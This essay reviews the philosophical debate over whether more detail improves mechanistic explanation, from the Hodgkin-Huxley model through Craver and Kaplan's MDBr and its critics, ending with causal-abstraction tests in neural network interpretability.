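# Do More Details Make a Better Explanation? Mechanistic Explanation and the Level of Detail in Neural Network Interpretability

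## How the dispute began: mechanisms, models and the nerve impulse (2000 to 2014)

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what they do and how they fit together. Physiologists explain the heart's pumping this way, and neuroscientists try to do the same for memory, vision and the firing of nerve cells. Around 2000, a group of philosophers of science called the "new mechanists" began to argue that most explanations in the life sciences have this form.

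Every real mechanism has more detail than anyone could write down. A nerve cell's membrane contains a vast number of ion channels, each a folded protein of many thousands of atoms, and any explanation of the cell has to leave out nearly all of this detail. It may be left out only because people have limited time and memory, in which case adding back any true detail would improve the explanation. Or some explanations may work better because of what they omit. Critics attributed the first view to the new mechanists, two of whom, Carl Craver and David Kaplan, replied in 2020 that they had never held it. Researchers who try to explain artificial neural networks now face the same choice, although they can read every number in the systems they study.

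### Mechanisms and models of them

In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Craver gave an influential early definition of mechanisms as entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Later definitions dropped regularity to include mechanisms that work only once or occasionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015, revised 2024) reports a minimal version as broadly accepted, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon. The phenomenon is the behaviour to be explained, and it determines which parts belong to the mechanism. For example, the mechanism by which a nerve cell fires includes potassium channels but not the cell's DNA, which belongs to many other mechanisms in the cell.

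Explanations of this sort are constitutive, meaning that they explain what a system does by how its parts work. An etiological explanation instead cites the events that led up to the phenomenon. When a balloon swells, the etiological explanation is that somebody heated it, and the constitutive explanation is that the molecules inside now move faster and strike the rubber harder. The dispute over detail concerns constitutive explanations.

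It also depends on distinguishing a mechanism from a model of it. The mechanism is the thing in the world, and the model is a description of it, such as a diagram, a set of equations or a computer program. Models have gaps that mechanisms don't. Modellers may leave things out without saying anything false, which is called abstraction. They may also describe the system in a way they know to be false in some respect, usually to simplify, which is called idealization.

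A model can also predict well without explaining anything. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which uses combinations of circles to predict where a planet will appear in the night sky but does not show why it moves. Philosophers call a model phenomenal if it reproduces a system's inputs and outputs without describing what happens inside. Craver was arguing against an older theory, the covering-law model, which holds that explaining something means deriving it from laws of nature. He defends the distinction between predicting and explaining on practical grounds. Someone who knows the mechanism can say how the system would behave if its parts changed or broke, or if it had to work in unusual conditions, and can therefore control it better than someone who has only a summary of its normal behaviour. A rough measure of how good an explanation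 is, then, is how many of these what-if questions it lets someone answer. By that measure, a more detailed model will seldom do worse than a sparser one.

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the distinction into a two-part test called the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. In a successful explanatory model, the variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables, often equations, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

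One model they examined, the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, fails the test. When people wag their two index fingers in opposite phase and gradually speed up, at a certain rate they slip into moving them in phase. The model predicts this switch with an equation for a single quantity, the phase difference between the fingers. That quantity is a feature of the behaviour, not part of the nervous system that produces it, so under 3M the equation describes the switch but does not explain it.

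### Hodgkin and Huxley's equation

The two sides argued most about a 1952 model of the nerve impulse by the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who had measured the electrical behaviour of the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre thick enough to take an electrode along its length. In a typical nerve cell at rest, the inside is 60 to 70 millivolts below the outside. When a stimulus passes a threshold, the voltage rises to roughly +35 millivolts and then falls below its resting level within a few milliseconds. This is the action potential, or nerve impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley showed that it happens because the membrane lets sodium ions in and then lets potassium ions out. They also showed that the membrane's conductance, the ease with which it passes each ion, depends on the voltage. Conductance in turn affects the current, which changes the voltage again.

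Their equation adds up four currents:

I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + G_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + G_L (V − V_L)

I is the total current across the membrane, and V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. The first term on the right is the current that charges the membrane as a capacitor. The other three terms are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of other ions. Each of these three is a conductance multiplied by a driving force, which is the difference between the present voltage and the voltage at which that ion would stop flowing. G_K and G_Na are the maximum conductances for potassium and sodium, which Hodgkin and Huxley measured. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and change with voltage and time. Hodgkin and Huxley could not measure these directly, so they chose formulas that fitted the recorded curves and were simple enough to calculate with.

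The potassium conductance at any moment is therefore the maximum multiplied by n⁴. Hodgkin and Huxley used the fourth power because, after a jump in voltage, the potassium conductance climbs slowly at first and then steeply, and the fourth power of a smoothly rising n follows that curve well. They also cautiously offered a physical picture, in which potassium can cross at a given spot only when four particles in the membrane have all moved into position. If each particle is in position with probability n, independently of the others, the chance that all four are in position is n × n × n × n, or n⁴. At n = 0.5 this is 0.0625. In present-day terms, a patch of membrane with 1,000 potassium channels would have about 62 of them open and would conduct at a sixteenth of its maximum. At n = 0.8, about 410 would be open.

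Nobody had observed a channel in 1952, and many physiologists distrusted the word for years afterwards. Craver quotes the biophysicist Bertil Hille, who remembered meetings between 1965 and 1973 at which prominent scientists would stand up and ask anyone who said "channel" to declare first that the term had no mechanistic implications.

### A sketch or an abstraction?

Craver takes the model, together with what physiologists of the time knew about membranes, to be a mechanism sketch, a description with gaps or placeholders where working parts should appear. The equation gives the size and timing of the conductance changes but not how the membrane produces them. The variables n, m and h are placeholders for that missing account, much as Ptolemy's circles were for the causes of planetary motion. Other formulas would have fitted the curves as well, and each might have suggested a different set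 of imaginary particles. Craver allows that the background knowledge about ions and currents provided a partial explanation. Over the following decades, Hille, Clay Armstrong and others worked out the rest, finding that the conductance changes come from proteins that span the membrane and change shape with the voltage. On the standard account of the sodium channel, a helix with positive charges along it rotates as the channel opens, and a ball on the end of a protein chain then plugs the pore. Craver holds that it took discoveries of this kind to explain the action potential rather than just model it.

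Craver relies heavily on the modellers' own testimony. Near the end of their paper, Hodgkin and Huxley warned readers not to take the good fit as evidence that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of the changes in permeability. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* (2008), Craver states flatly that they insist the model is not an explanation. He leaves out what comes directly after the warning, which Arnon Levy quotes in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014). Hodgkin and Huxley say there that they consider it established that fairly simple permeability changes of the kind they had deduced are "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena the equations fit. They therefore claimed to explain how permeability changes produce an impulse, while disclaiming an explanation of how the membrane changes its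 permeability.

Levy builds on the claim by distinguishing a sketch, which omits what its maker does not know and ought to include, from an abstraction, which omits what the explanation does not need, whether or not anyone knows it. On his reading, Hodgkin and Huxley treated the membrane as a large collection of gates. They assumed only that each gate passes one kind of ion, is either open or shut, and switches at random, with odds that depend on the voltage and not on its neighbours. The term n⁴ is then the share of potassium gates open at a given moment, and the membrane's conductance is the sum over all the gates.

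The randomness of individual gates averages out in large numbers. If each gate has a one-in-sixteen chance of being open, a patch of membrane with 1,000 gates will typically have 62 open, give or take 8, which is a noticeable fluctuation. A patch with a million gates will have 62,500 open, give or take about 240, or less than half of one per cent. The all-or-nothing openings of single gates thus add up to a smooth curve that a differential equation can describe. Levy calls this strategy aggregative abstraction and also finds it in ecology, epidemiology and population genetics, where a modeller reduces individual organisms or genes to a few properties and tracks the collection.

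Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence that there were many gates, though none of it came from the structure of channels. They looked for the electrical trace that carrier molecules would leave when moving ions across the membrane, and did not find it. Warming the axon made the conductance change faster but left its maximum unchanged, as expected if heat makes gates switch faster without adding more of them. Stronger confirmation came in 1980, when Frederick Sigworth and Erwin Neher published recordings from single sodium channels. The current through one channel jumped on and off at random, but several hundred such records added together gave a smooth curve like that of a whole cell. John Connor and Charles Stevens had already adapted Hodgkin and Huxley's equation to gastropod neurons in 1971 by adding another potassium current, and modellers still build equations for other neurons on the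 same pattern.

Levy's history has a weak spot. He admits that Hodgkin and Huxley never set out the crowd-of-gates picture in an organized way, and he has to assemble it from scattered passages. Hodgkin also recalled in 1992 that once it became clear how little they could learn about molecules from the electrical data, he and Huxley "settled for the more pedestrian aim" of finding a simple set of equations. The omission that Levy calls deliberate seems to have been unavoidable at first. This weakens his case only somewhat, because the explanation may not need a detail even if nobody could have supplied it at the time.

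The two philosophers mostly agree on the physiology. Levy accepts that the model doesn't explain how a gate opens, and that this was worth finding out. They disagree about whether the missing detail would have improved the explanation. If the question is why conductance depends on voltage, n⁴ is a placeholder for an explanation based on the protein's shape. If the question is how a mass of molecular events adds up to one impulse, n⁴ is the explanation, and the rotating helix adds nothing to it. Levy wants mechanists to have a category for omissions of the second sort, because calling a model a "sketch" implies that every omission still needs to be filled in.

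### The charge against the mechanists

By 2013 the complaint already extended beyond one equation. Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms*, argued that mechanists had overemphasised the specifics of parts and operations. Bechtel had helped to found the new mechanism, so the criticism came from within the movement. When a system's behaviour depends on its pattern of causal connections, scientists explain it by leaving out the specifics and analysing the pattern with tools such as graph theory. The paper's example comes from research on network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur often in biological networks.

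One well-known motif is the feed-forward loop. In a common form, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when both X and Y are active. A short pulse of X ends before enough of Y's product has built up, so Z stays off. A lasting signal switches Z on after a delay, and when X stops, Z stops at once. Any genes with this wiring and suitable rates will filter out brief signals. Adding the names and shapes of the proteins would tie the explanation to one organism without making it clearer why the filter works.

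Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, went further and denied that a model has to resemble its target in order to explain it. One of their cases is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model of a fluid in which identical particles hop along the links of a hexagonal grid, all at the same speed, and scatter by a few fixed rules when they meet. No real fluid is made of such particles, but averaged over large regions they flow through a channel as water or oil does, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls, with a parabolic profile. Batterman and Rice locate the explanation in an account of why the details that distinguish one fluid from another, and from the grid, make no difference at large scales. On this account, more molecular detail about water would be irrelevant to explaining the flow.

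A mechanist can partly answer this by pointing out that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern that very different systems share. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a later defence of their view, stresses this against critics who took minimal models to explain particular systems. Details about water could still improve an explanation of how water flows through a particular pipe. The example is a bigger problem for 3M than for any claim about detail, because the hops on the grid don't correspond to anything that molecules do.

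Mazviita Chirimuuta (2013), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, gave the name "More Details the Better", or MDB, to the disputed thesis that adding any detail about a mechanism improves the explanation. The thesis is now usually called More Details Are Better. One of her examples is contrast normalization in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. A neuron there responds more strongly as the contrast of a striped pattern rises, but the response levels off. In 1992 David Heeger modelled this by dividing the neuron's own input by the pooled activity of many neurons plus a constant. In a simple version, the response is c²/(c² + s²) of its maximum, where c is the contrast and s is the constant. If s is 20 per cent, the neuron reaches half its maximum response at 20 per cent contrast, 80 per cent at 40 per cent contrast, and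 94 per cent at 80 per cent contrast.

Matteo Carandini and Heeger proposed in 2012 that nervous systems perform this same division in many places, with different circuits using different biophysical mechanisms, and called it a canonical neural computation. Chirimuuta concludes that close study of any one circuit's biophysics does little to explain why the computation is so common. She looks for the explanation in what the division does for the coding of information. She grants that mechanistic models show how a circuit works, but she disputes Kaplan's claim that all explanation in computational neuroscience is mechanistic, and notes that Craver had left room for other kinds in 2007.

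### Was the charge fair?

The critics' best evidence is Kaplan's *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (2011). Kaplan writes that 3M fits a "highly plausible assumption" that "the more accurate and detailed the model is", the better it explains, all other things being equal. Later writers shortened this to "the more detail, the better". But in the same passage Kaplan denies that only completely detailed models explain, and he describes progress as the addition of "mechanistically relevant details". Because he restricts the claim to relevant details, he does not hold MDB if it is taken literally, as a thesis about any detail whatever. For example, adding the squid's genome to Hodgkin and Huxley's equation would add a great deal of detail but, on the restricted claim, would not improve the explanation.

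A narrower form of the charge still holds. Kaplan gives two reasons why a modeller might leave out mechanistic details, and both are excuses: the computation would become intractable, or nobody knows the details yet. Chirimuuta infers that for Kaplan the best model would be the complete one, if someone could build and run it, and that abstraction itself never makes an explanation better. I am at best half convinced by this reading of the passage, because "relevant" could exclude a great deal. But Kaplan names no case in which leaving out a true detail of the working parts is itself an improvement, and Levy, Bechtel and the others had collected such cases.

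The wording of 3M itself gives the critics less support. Chirimuuta points out that in Kaplan's 2011 paper a model explains "to the extent that" its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism, a phrase missing from the joint paper of the same year. The phrase suggests a sliding scale, but the scale measures how much of the model corresponds to real parts, so a model with only three variables satisfies even Kaplan's version completely if all three do.

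The Stanford Encyclopedia entry says that critics have misread 3M, and names Levy, Bechtel, Chirimuuta, Batterman and Rice among those who attached the "more details" thesis to it. According to the entry, 3M requires only that a constitutive explanation convey some information about the underlying mechanism. Craver co-wrote the entry, so it is one party's account of the dispute, though it appears in a reference work. The charge of misreading is justified for the joint wording of 3M, which the entry quotes. The entry also cites the page where Kaplan endorsed more accurate and detailed models, but only to show that he accepts idealized and abstract ones.

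Craver's 2006 paper supports both sides of the dispute. He writes that an ideally complete description would include everything relevant to the phenomenon and would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings", who cannot keep track of so much at once. The right degree of abstraction, he says, depends on how the model is used. But he also argues that explanations without the realizing details "invariably" let us answer fewer what-if questions than the same explanations with those details added.

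He also defines the phenomenon very broadly. A full account of the action potential has to cover its dependence on the width of the axon, its behaviour under laboratory conditions that no living squid would meet, and its failure under tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels. It also has to cover by-products such as the gating charge, a slight movement of charge as a sodium channel opens, which apparently plays no role in the cell's signalling. Few facts about a channel are then irrelevant, and "all the relevant details" comes close to "all the details". Most of those facts would be irrelevant if the phenomenon were only the shape of the voltage curve. Under Craver's experimental test for relevance, a part belongs to the mechanism if altering the part changes the behaviour of the whole and altering the behaviour of the whole changes the part. Researchers have to decide which behaviour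 to observe before they can run that test.

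## Craver and Kaplan's reply, and the objections to it (2015 to 2024)

Other mechanists had begun to answer the charge before Craver and Kaplan did. Tudor Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, proposed using mathematical simulations to test whether a description of a mechanism has left out anything relevant. Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini (2016) argued that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation omits many details. Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, made a similar case about Blue Brain, which simulates cortical tissue in fine detail, and Spaun, which performs several tasks with simpler simulated neurons. He argued that a model that kept everything might be as complex as the brain it was meant to explain.

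### From MDB to MDBr

Craver and Kaplan's article *Are More Details Better?* appeared online in 2018 and in print in 2020. It starts from the modest reading of their 3M requirement, that some details are necessary. This reading sets a minimum but leaves open whether further details help.

Craver and Kaplan then treat the phenomenon being explained as a contrast, P versus P′. On this view, one can explain why a nerve cell fires rather than staying at rest, or why it fires ten times a second rather than fifty, but not simply why it fires. Different parts of the cell may matter to each question.

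Craver and Kaplan then define completeness relative to the contrast and name it after Wesley Salmon, the philosopher who revived causal accounts of explanation. The Salmon-complete mechanism for P versus P′ contains "all and only the factors constitutively relevant" to that contrast. Kohár (2018), in *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts*, interprets a factor as relevant if changing it would turn P into P′. Even a Salmon-complete description therefore leaves out most of what is true of the system.

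Craver and Kaplan use these definitions to replace the thesis that critics attributed to them. That thesis, MDB, is that if model M contains more details about a mechanism than model M*, then M explains better. Their replacement, MDBr, is that if M contains more explanatorily relevant details than M* about the Salmon-complete mechanism for P versus P′, then M has more explanatory force for P versus P′, all things equal.

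Craver and Kaplan accept that modellers may leave out even relevant details to make a model easier to understand or calculate with. But they count these as non-explanatory virtues, so leaving out the details makes the model easier to use without improving its explanation of the contrast.

The reply resolves much of the disagreement with Levy. His two questions about the nerve impulse become two contrasts. The rotating helix helps to explain why a membrane's conductance changes with voltage rather than staying constant, but may be irrelevant to why the total current is smooth rather than jerky. Both sides can agree about which details to include in each answer. But which details belong in an explanation now depends almost entirely on the contrast and the test of relevance, and the objections concentrate on these.

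### One car, many mechanisms

Kohár's example is a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour. Someone may ask why it is doing 90 rather than standing still, or rather than doing 80 or 88. Kohár gives only the speeds, and the mechanical details here are added for illustration. Cutting the ignition, draining the tank or disengaging the clutch will stop the car, so the ignition, the fuel and the clutch all belong to the mechanism for the contrast with standing still. None of these changes would leave the car cruising at 88. For that, the driver eases the accelerator a little. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it is about 4 per cent lower at 88 than at 90, and the engine needs slightly less force. At 80 it is about 21 per cent lower than at 90, and the driver eases the accelerator further. The contrasts with 80 and 88 involve the same parts at different settings.

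Kohár counts three mechanisms here, two of which probably coincide. But there are also contrasts with 89, 87.5 and every other speed, so one car at one speed seems to contain an unlimited number of mechanisms. This is especially awkward for Craver, who holds that mechanisms exist whether or not anyone discovers them. Kohár adds that having a separate mechanism for each contrast doesn't match scientific practice, in which researchers use one model to answer questions about many contrasts.

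Craver and Kaplan could reply that a Salmon-complete mechanism is only a selection from the car's parts, and that the many possible selections don't add anything to the car. Ten parts, for example, allow 1,023 different selections of one or more. The reply seems sound, but by making it they would concede that the contrast comes from the person asking.

Kohár's own repair starts from that concession. Each broadly defined phenomenon, such as the car's motion, has one mechanism, which can be described more or less completely. Explanatory texts are separate from these descriptions. They answer particular why-questions, and only they involve contrasts. The answer to "why 90 rather than 80?" lists some of the car's actual parts and settings, along with replacements that would have produced 80. A mechanic can give a good answer without knowing how the fuel injectors work, so an explanation can answer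 its question adequately even if the description behind it is incomplete. The repair keeps nearly all of Craver and Kaplan's position but drops the idea that the contrast exists in the car itself.

### How far down?

In 2021 Kohár and Beate Krickel turned this into a procedure. Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, in *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?*, illustrate it with a nerve cell whose impulse always peaks at 30 millivolts rather than higher:

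1. Find the mechanism that produces the actual impulse.
2. Find the mechanisms that would produce higher peaks, whether of 31, 50 or 70 millivolts.
3. Pick out the one among them that is most similar to the actual mechanism.
4. List the differences between these two, and keep only those that also separate the actual mechanism from all the other higher-peaking ones.

The last step removes a lot of detail. Suppose an unusual variant of a channel protein would raise the peak to 31 millivolts, but many mechanisms with higher peaks lack it. This step then removes the variant from the list, because it does not explain why the peak is at 30 millivolts rather than at any higher value.

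What remains can be quite abstract. Krickel and colleagues discuss neuroscientist Pascal Fries's hypothesis about why a signal passes from one population of neurons to another rather than dying out. The populations may differ in their number of cells, axon length and pattern of connections. According to the hypothesis, the signal passes because the receiving neurons are most excitable when the sending neurons fire. The explanation is that the two populations are synchronized rather than not, and it doesn't describe how their neurons are connected.

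Their main case is Alzheimer's disease, in which some patients show cognitive deficits and others at the same stage do not. Yu and colleagues (2017) divided the brain into 90 regions and measured how closely the regions' activity was synchronized in five frequency bands. In healthy people, some regions are hubs, with far more connections than the rest. Patients whose hubs had lost more connectivity had poorer cognitive scores. Krickel and colleagues argue that a full list of each patient's connections would not improve this explanation, because the connections differ from brain to brain while the damage to hubs is common to the patients with deficits. They acknowledge that the findings are so far correlational. The case therefore shows what a complete but coarse explanation could look like, but does not establish that this one is true.

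A harder problem remains, which Kohár and Krickel call the vertical version of "more details are better". Synchrony depends on the timing of impulses, which depends on channels, which in turn depend on atoms. If changes to the atoms can alter whether the signal passes, then facts about atoms look relevant, and MDBr implies that adding details from each lower level improves the explanation. Restricting the explanation to relevant details therefore doesn't by itself prevent an account of spatial memory from having to include facts about quarks.

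Kohár and Krickel would stop an explanation at "crucial points of intervention", the places where someone could bring about the intended phenomenon with the least effort. A driver slows a car by easing off the accelerator, for example, not by rearranging the fuel's molecules. The proposal fits how people fix things, but it doesn't clearly solve the problem. Krickel and colleagues want the stopping point to rest on objective criteria rather than on anyone's taste or interests, yet they also allow that the least effort may depend on which experimental tools are available. Inventing a finer electrode could then change where an explanation stops, even if the brain stayed the same.

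### Quarter-neurons

Craver and Kaplan's definition of completeness relies on the term "constitutively relevant" to separate the details that count from those that don't. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, published before their article, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that the mechanists' tests cannot draw this distinction.

Franklin-Hall's example is a neuron's capacity to release neurotransmitter at one end when it receives neurotransmitter at the other. In the textbook explanation, neurotransmitter molecules bind to receptors, sodium enters, a wave of channel openings travels along the cell, calcium enters at the far end, and small sacs of neurotransmitter fuse with the membrane and release their contents. She compares this explanation with three models that are true of the same cell but explain the capacity badly. The first cites a slight vibration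 of the membrane that always accompanies the binding but has no effect on what follows. The second divides the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The third describes every atom.

The quarter-neurons cause the most trouble. They pass Craver's two-way experimental test, because damaging a quarter of the neuron can stop transmitter release, and exposing the neuron to transmitter changes what each quarter does. They also pass the other tests that Franklin-Hall collects from Craver's work, such as having stable properties and being detectable with several independent instruments.

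The same difficulty affects the choice of level. Many mechanists recommend explaining a behaviour by the parts one level down. These parts are the mechanism's immediate components, which nobody can identify without first distinguishing components from chunks. Franklin-Hall also doubts that mechanists have a principled reason to stop at that level. They hold that opening the black box improves an explanation, so they ought to say why opening the smaller boxes inside it does not improve the explanation further.

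Craver has since changed the test. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) counts something as a component if it lies causally between a mechanism's input and output, and treats the old two-way experiments as evidence that it does. This answers a different objection, that the old test seemed to require causation between a whole and its own parts. It does little about quarter-neurons, which also lie between the input and the output. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) argues that the revised account fails and offers a rival.

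Mechanists can give a better answer by comparing models instead of trying to disqualify some of them. Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, ranks models, all else being equal, by how many relevant what-if questions they let us answer. Anyone with the textbook model can work out that the impulse would fail if the sodium were removed from the fluid around the cell, but someone who knows only that four chunks affect one another in turn cannot. By this standard, quarter-neurons are still parts, but poor ones for most purposes.

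But the same measure favours the atomic model, which in principle answers every question that the textbook model answers and many more. Only the restriction to what is "relevant" can prevent this. Most rearrangements of the atoms in a neuron would not affect the release of transmitter, so the differences among them don't matter if the contrast is between release and no release. Franklin-Hall's problem of where to stop thus becomes the question of when finer facts stop making a difference.

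### Scarlet cards and red cards

The philosopher James Woodward, whose work on causation many mechanists draw on, answers that question with the idea of conditional irrelevance. Once a coarser fact is fixed, finer facts are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if changing them makes no further difference to it. The coarser explanation is then at least as good as the finer one. For example, if 62 of the 1,000 identical potassium gates in a patch of membrane are open, there are more than 10⁹⁹ possibilities for which 62 they are. Every one of these gives the same current at a given voltage, so listing the open gates adds nothing to an explanation that already gives their number.

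MDBr does not obviously deliver this result. Opening any one extra gate would raise the current slightly, so under a simple wiggling test the state of every gate is relevant. A model that listed all 1,000 states would contain more relevant details than a model that gave only the number of open gates, so by MDBr it should explain better. Kohár and Krickel's fourth step avoids this problem. Suppose the question is why the patch passes this current rather than twice as much. The patches that pass twice as much all have 124 open gates, but no particular gate has to be open in all of them. Craver and Kaplan need a condition like this for their thesis to exclude the list.

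Woodward's related principle of proportionality concerns how broadly to describe a cause. In the standard example, from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck only at red cards pecks at a scarlet one. Saying that the card was red seems to explain this better than saying that it was scarlet. According to *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard 2020), the principle requires an explanation to convey accurate information about the conditions under which the outcome would have been different, and only such information. "Because it was scarlet" falsely suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson card.

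Craver and Kaplan can agree that the shade is irrelevant to pecking versus not pecking. MDBr implies that adding it brings no gain, but proportionality implies that adding it makes the explanation worse, which is the kind of result Levy and Chirimuuta wanted. The word "only" in the definition of Salmon-completeness also suggests that surplus detail is a defect, although MDBr itself does not penalize it.

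However, proportionality may favor bad explanations. In another 2016 paper, Franklin-Hall supposes that the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had tickled it or offered it food. "It pecked because it saw a red card, or was tickled, or was offered food" covers more of the conditions under which the pigeon would peck, so by that standard it should be the best explanation so far, even though it is plainly worse.

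Blanchard replies that a causal explanation should identify interventions that would have changed what happened. Nobody tickled or fed the pigeon, so replacing the red card with a blue one would have prevented the peck. Someone told that the card was red would know what to change, unlike someone told only the three-way alternative. Blanchard limits this argument to single events. If the question is why pigeons peck in general, he thinks a list of all the ways to make them peck is a perfectly good answer. The right amount of abstraction can therefore depend on the question.

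Darren Bradley gives a different diagnosis in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, arguing that omitting a detail can add information. "If the card is red, the pigeon pecks" entails "if the card is scarlet, the pigeon pecks", but not the reverse. The first sentence has the less detailed condition but is more informative, because it also covers crimson and brick-red cards. Bradley makes the argument using a conductor whom any cough would annoy, a case with the same form as the pigeon's.

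On this account, an explanation has a basis, which states the conditions that held, and a link, which is a conditional leading from such conditions to the outcome. Adding detail to the basis makes it more informative, but adding detail to the link's condition makes the link less informative, because it then covers fewer cases. The most informative explanation of the peck has a detailed basis (the card was scarlet) and a sparse link (the pigeon pecks if a card is red). The account also makes Franklin-Hall's alternative harmless, since the link can cover tickling and feeding while the basis records which of the conditions actually held.

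If Bradley is right, a version of MDB survives with "information" in place of "details", and the examples that seemed to refute it had detail in the wrong place. He and the mechanists still disagree about the scarlet card. Bradley wants the shade in the basis because he thinks it is always good to have more information, whereas Craver and Kaplan's definition excludes it because nothing in the contrast depends on it. Their restriction seems preferable here, because the card's weight and its printer's name are also information, and neither helps to explain the peck.

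### An ideal that nobody should reach

Lauren Ross and Woodward raise a more general doubt in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. Craver had told them in correspondence that he was not committed to "more details the better", and cited his 2006 remarks on how unwieldy an ideally complete explanation would be. Ross and Woodward say this raises questions about the notion of an "ideal" explanation, but they do not pursue those questions. One such question is why anyone should judge explanations by how close they come to an ideal that nobody ought to achieve.

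The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms, which Craver co-wrote, suggests in answer that completeness be treated as relative. Models can then be compared without knowing what a complete model would include, just as someone can tell which of two maps shows more streets without having a map that shows them all. The entry also denies that an incomplete model is necessarily deficient for its purpose, since otherwise nobody would ever have had a satisfactory explanation of anything.

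This works when one model contains everything in another and something more. Rival models more often leave out different things, as Blue Brain and Spaun do. To say which of the two has more relevant details, we would need a way to count them, and Craver and Kaplan's definitions do not settle whether an ion channel counts as one detail or as several thousand atoms. So MDBr may well be true but rank few of the models that scientists have to choose between.

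At least some of the entry's authors believe that the need to use the latest tools often leads scientists to collect ever finer data, unproductively, about microscopic and often irrelevant aspects of a system. They grant that recognizing completeness as a norm can seem to encourage such work.

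## What experiments on neural networks show about levels of detail

Researchers who study artificial neural networks start with the complete low-level detail that neuroscientists never reach, however fine their data. A trained network consists of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. Anyone who has the file can read every weight, record every intermediate value and rerun the network with any of them changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that this freedom to intervene allows more rigour than is possible in studies of the human brain.

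A complete description is only an ideal for a squid's axon, but it already exists for a language model. One could write out a whole model as a single giant function, but Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that this "on its own, would be useless" for explaining what the network does in a specific context, because it would not pick out the causal paths from a particular input to a particular output.

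If Millière and Buckner are right, MDB, the thesis that any added detail improves an explanation, fails for neural networks, though they do not discuss it. MDBr, which counts only relevant details, avoids this problem if most weights are irrelevant to the question asked. It is not obvious that they are, since a small change to almost any weight will slightly change many of the outputs. A defender of either thesis could also reply, as Craver did about ideally complete descriptions, that the list of weights contains the explanation even though people can't take it in.

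In practice, researchers have looked for larger units to describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins the modern part of this history in 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges and the later layers detected more complex patterns. Others found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to features. These are patterns of activity, often directions across many neurons, that researchers take to represent one property. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that features connect to form circuits that carry out a computation. Olah named this line of research mechanistic interpretability.

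### Swapping a partial sum

Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a simple description of a circuit's computation is true of the complicated system. Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it first computes a + b and then adds c. The researcher runs the network on 5, 1 and 0 and records the activity at the place where it supposedly holds the partial sum, 6. The researcher then runs it on 2, 3 and 4, which normally gives 9, but replaces the activity at that place with the recorded activity. If the proposal is right, the network will add 4 to 6 and output 10.

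If the network instead adds b + c first and stores that sum in the same place, the recorded activity represents 1, and the output will be 2 + 1, or 3. Both proposals predict the same output for every ordinary sum, so the swap is needed to tell them apart. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the prediction, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

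A third run, on 4, 2 and 9, also has a partial sum of 6, so a swap from this run should also give 10. If it does, it makes no difference which numbers produced the partial sum once that sum is fixed. The swaps therefore offer a way to check Woodward's conditional irrelevance, the condition that MDBr needs if it is to exclude surplus detail. The tests are based on 2019 definitions by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, who were not writing about MDBr.

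### Maps that fit any network

A network rarely stores a partial sum in one neuron. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activity as a new set of variables. They swap the values of some of these variables and convert the result back into neural activity. They train the map so that the network's outputs after swaps match those of the proposed algorithm as closely as possible. Most studies allow only linear maps, which roughly choose new axes for the same activity, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

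*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without some such restriction, and under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that performs the task, so the test can't show which algorithm the network uses. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that would produce it. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table, assigning each state whatever value the algorithm needs. In the addition example, an algorithm that adds a and b first and one that adds b and c first would both pass, whatever the network was doing.

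Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the match reached 100 per cent even in untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

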